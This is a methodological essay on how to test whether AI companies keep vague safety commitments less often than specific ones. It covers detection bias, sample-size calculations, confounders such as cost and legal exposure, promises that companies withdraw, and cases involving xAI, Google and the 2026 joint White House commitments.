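The main comparison should cover only commitments that bind the company to something, with those that score 0 for obligation treated separately. A company that says it "may consider" a pause has kept its word whatever it does, so including such commitments would make vague wording look reliable.

The test should also compare promises made by the same company. Suppose a careful company makes 20 specific promises and 5 vague ones and breaks 20 percent of each. A careless company makes 5 specific promises and 20 vague ones and breaks 60 percent of each. Together, they break 7 of their 25 specific promises (28 percent) and 13 of their 25 vague ones (52 percent). Vague wording seems to nearly double the failure rate, although it makes no difference at either company. Calculating the gap within each company and then averaging the results gives the correct answer of zero.

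### Failures that nobody can see

The main pitfall is that outsiders can check a larger share of the specific promises than of the vague ones. Suppose companies have made 60 specific promises and 40 vague ones and break 30 percent of each, so wording has no effect on whether they keep a promise. Suppose also that outsiders can check 90 percent of the specific promises but only 20 percent of the vague ones.

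| | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 60 | 40 |
| Promises that companies broke | 18 | 12 |
| Promises that outsiders can check | 54 | 8 |
| Checkable promises that companies broke | 16.2 | 2.4 |
| Checkable promises that companies kept | 37.8 | 5.6 |

A researcher could calculate the failure rate from these figures in three ways:

| Method | Specific | Vague |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the failures that outsiders see | 16.2 / 60 = 27% | 2.4 / 40 = 6% |
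| Count every promise as broken unless outsiders can see that the company kept it | 22.2 / 60 = 37% | 34.4 / 40 = 86% |
| Leave out promises that outsiders can't check | 16.2 / 54 = 30% | 2.4 / 8 = 30% |

Counting only visible failures makes vague promises look more than four times as reliable as specific ones. Anyone who works from a list of known failures risks this mistake. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, for example, collects inconsistent statements and broken promises by AI companies. Such lists help hold companies to account, but they omit promises that companies quietly kept or quietly broke.

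Counting missing evidence as failure makes vague promises look more than twice as bad as specific ones. Reading each zero in Wang and colleagues' scores as a broken promise would have this effect, and they warn against it.

Two cases from 2025 and 2026 show why breaches of precise commitments are easier to detect. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring, reports that xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could compare the score with the limit.

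Google, by contrast, promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said that its evaluation of the earlier model applied, and later that it had done additional evaluations. The increase looks material, but the framework doesn't define "material", and outsiders couldn't see the additional evaluations. A list of proven failures would probably include xAI but not Google, because the two companies worded their rules differently.

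Leaving out the uncheckable promises gives the right failure rate in the example only because outsiders were equally likely to be able to check kept and broken promises. Suppose instead that companies publish evidence mainly when it makes them look good, so that outsiders can check 25 percent of the vague promises that companies kept and 10 percent of those they broke. Outsiders would see 7 kept and 1.2 broken, an apparent failure rate of 15 percent. Leaks have the opposite effect, because employees rarely tell journalists about promises their employer kept. If outsiders learned about 15 percent of the kept promises and 30 percent of the broken ones, the apparent failure rate would be 46 percent.

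A researcher can still set limits on the failure rates without knowing which of these is happening. The first two rows of the table of methods show the lowest possible rate, which assumes every uncheckable promise was kept, and the highest, which assumes every one was broken. The rate is between 27 and 37 percent for specific promises and between 6 and 86 percent for vague ones, so public evidence alone could not show which group did worse.

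### How many promises a test needs

Even with perfect evidence, a small test could easily miss a real difference. Suppose that companies break 30 percent of their specific promises and 50 percent of their vague ones. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of promises needed in each group is then:

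n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.3)² = 93

The 0.4 is the average of the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and an 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a smaller difference takes far more promises, with about 360 needed in each group to tell a 30 percent failure rate from a 40 percent one.

The formula assumes that every promise is an independent case. Promises from one company share the same managers, budget and lawyers, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, which is 0 if one promise's outcome says nothing about another's and 1 if all of a company's promises share the same fate. If each company makes 15 promises, the correlation is 0.2, and wording varies mainly between companies, the requirement grows by a factor of:

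1 + (15 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.8

This raises the number of promises needed in each group from 93 to about 350, or 700 in total. If each company made 15 promises, the test would need about 47 companies, roughly four times the number that have published frameworks.

Zhu had the same problem when comparing revisions that companies had described in prose with those they had itemised. In an earlier round of coding, a test that treated every change as independent gave a p-value of 0.04, which many researchers would report as a real difference. Zhu's main test instead treated each of the eight revisions as a unit. It calculated the difference for all 56 ways of labelling three revisions "prose" and five "itemised", and counted how often it was at least as large as the real one. This test gave a p-value of 0.07 with the earlier codes and 0.13 with the final ones, and Zhu concluded that the data did not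 establish a difference.

Comparing specific and vague promises within each company largely avoids the need for a larger sample, because whatever a company's promises have in common affects both kinds. About 93 promises of each kind would be enough if every company makes some of both and wording matters about equally at each. Twelve companies could supply that many.

But those promises must have outcomes that somebody can establish. If outsiders can check 90 percent of specific promises and 20 percent of vague ones, researchers would need to start with 104 specific promises and 465 vague ones. Zhu's counts for one framework from each of seven companies total only about 300 commitments of all kinds, and many are conditional promises that no model has yet triggered. A promise that applies at every release would give several results, but a company that skips a test once will probably skip it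 again, so those results would add less information than results from new promises.

### Rival explanations

Suppose that a well-designed test found that companies break vague promises more often. Something other than the wording could still be responsible.

Company size is the most obvious confounder, and it may be why members of the Frontier Model Forum did so well on the White House commitments. Large companies have the resources to write detailed policies, carry them out and publish the evidence. Comparing promises within a company controls for size fairly well, as long as the company did not change much during the study.

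It does not account for legal exposure, because one company can write differently in different documents, as Anthropic does in its voluntary policy and its legal compliance framework. If companies word their enforceable promises loosely but take more care to keep them, vague promises will look better than they should. Researchers should therefore record whether each promise was legally enforceable when the company made it, and compare enforceable promises only with one another.

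The hardest rival explanation to rule out is that companies word promises more precisely when they are easy to keep. A company may set an exact deadline for publishing a report because it can easily meet it, but stay vague about pausing development because a pause could cost it billions. Every company could then keep its precise promises much more often than its vague ones, even if the wording had no effect.

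Before any outcome is known, people who are not scoring the wording could rate how much each promise would cost to keep and record whether the company was already doing what it promised. Researchers would then compare promises of similar cost. The ratings would be rough because outsiders don't know a company's budget, but raters could at least tell that delaying a product costs more than publishing a web page.

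Timing could also distort the results. Competitive pressure has grown since 2023, so a promise due in 2026 may have been harder to keep than a similar one due in 2024. If companies have also changed how they write promises, pooling several years could make an effect of competition look like an effect of wording. Comparing promises from the same year would help, but it would shrink the sample.

### Precise promises that companies withdraw

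A company can avoid breaking a precise promise by withdrawing it first. In the earlier example of 60 specific promises, companies would break 18. If they foresee 15 of those failures and withdraw the promises before they fall due, they break only 3 of the remaining 45, a failure rate of 7 percent. Counting the 15 withdrawals as failures brings the rate back to 30 percent.

But companies also withdraw promises they could have kept, for instance because they found a better test. If they also withdrew 10 such promises, counting every withdrawal as a failure would give a failure rate of 47 percent (28 out of 60), while leaving out all withdrawals would give 9 percent (3 out of 35).

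Withdrawals distort the results less for vague promises, because a company has little reason to withdraw one. Meta, for example, could release almost any model and argue that it had reduced the risk to "moderate levels". A study that ignored withdrawals would therefore overstate how often companies keep precise promises, and one that counted every withdrawal as a failure would probably understate it. It is better to report, for each kind of wording, the share of promises still in force when they fell due and the share of those that the company kept.

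xAI's framework shows how difficult these cases can be. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. If the draft counted as a commitment, its thresholds were in force when xAI released the model, and "withdrawn before it fell due" would be too kind. If a draft doesn't bind a company, there was nothing to withdraw.

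A company can also escape a precise promise without editing it, by deciding that the condition has not been met. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though Gallagher reports that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A coder who accepts a company's own judgement of whether it crossed a threshold will record some broken promises as "not yet due", and this would happen most often where crossing the threshold would have the most serious consequences for the company.

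Researchers could already study withdrawals using Zhu's published coding sheet, which contains the old and new wording of each commitment. Companies weakened, removed or moved 230 of roughly 540 old commitments. Researchers could score the old wording for specificity and check whether companies changed the more specific commitments in these ways more often. This would test whether specific commitments survive, not whether companies keep them. The test would also be biased, because a commitment with a number and a date gives a company more to loosen. For example, Google DeepMind could remove the "2x" from its threshold only because the threshold had included a figure.

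### What the five examples suggest

The five commitments scored for wording, checkability and delivery can't settle whether the prediction holds. OpenAI's compute promise and Google DeepMind's 2x threshold had the same outcome despite very different wording scores, and the outcomes of the 14-day wait and the trust and safety clause are mostly unknown. The examples were also chosen to show different kinds of text, so they don't fairly represent what companies promise.

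The Seoul promise to publish a framework is the most informative of the five. All twenty signatories had the same text, so wording can't explain why twelve published a framework and eight did not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. Five companies from elsewhere hadn't either, so nationality doesn't fully explain the difference. Differences between companies can be large even when the wording is identical, and a test that doesn't account for them could easily attribute their effect to the wording.

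Outsiders learned about the shortfall in the compute promise because several people spoke to journalists. If the team had received its full share, there would probably have been no story, and a grader would have had to write "cannot be told". So even this promise, the best-worded of the five examples, can bias a study towards finding failures.

### The data for a decisive test

Public documents can't show whether companies kept most of their vague promises. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether companies comply with their frameworks remain limited. More scoring of published texts would not change that.

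Researchers would first need a public register that records each commitment's exact text, date, wording scores, estimated cost and enforceability. New promises are the best place to start because nobody knows how they will turn out. On 30 September 2026, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It calls for controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of models, for outside evaluation and for an independent board-level committee to review reports on the controls. The White House announced no means of enforcing it.

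Scorers could grade that text now. A promise to monitor alignment would get no point for stating a threshold, while outsiders could probably find out whether a company has set up the committee. All six companies signed the same document, so researchers would compare the document's promises with one another within each company.

Access is the harder requirement, because auditors would need to check a random sample of promises, including ones that outsiders couldn't judge from public evidence. Without random selection, companies would offer the promises they had kept, and journalists would pursue the ones they hadn't. Eight specific and eight vague promises from each of twelve companies would give 96 of each kind, just above the calculated minimum of 93. The audits that Illinois will require could supply some of the outcomes if the auditors publish a result for each promise, not just an overall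 verdict.

Even an auditor with full access couldn't tell whether some promises were kept, such as the one to "empower" trust and safety teams. These promises should have their own category, since scoring them as "kept" or "broken" would measure the scorers' definitions. The test would work best on moderately vague wording, such as "we will regularly review our safeguards", where an auditor could find out whether any review took place.

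If companies broke 30 percent of their vague promises, auditing a sample of 96 would give an estimate within about 14 percentage points of that rate, after allowing for the similarity of promises from the same company. The public evidence in the worked example could only show that the rate was between 6 and 86 percent.
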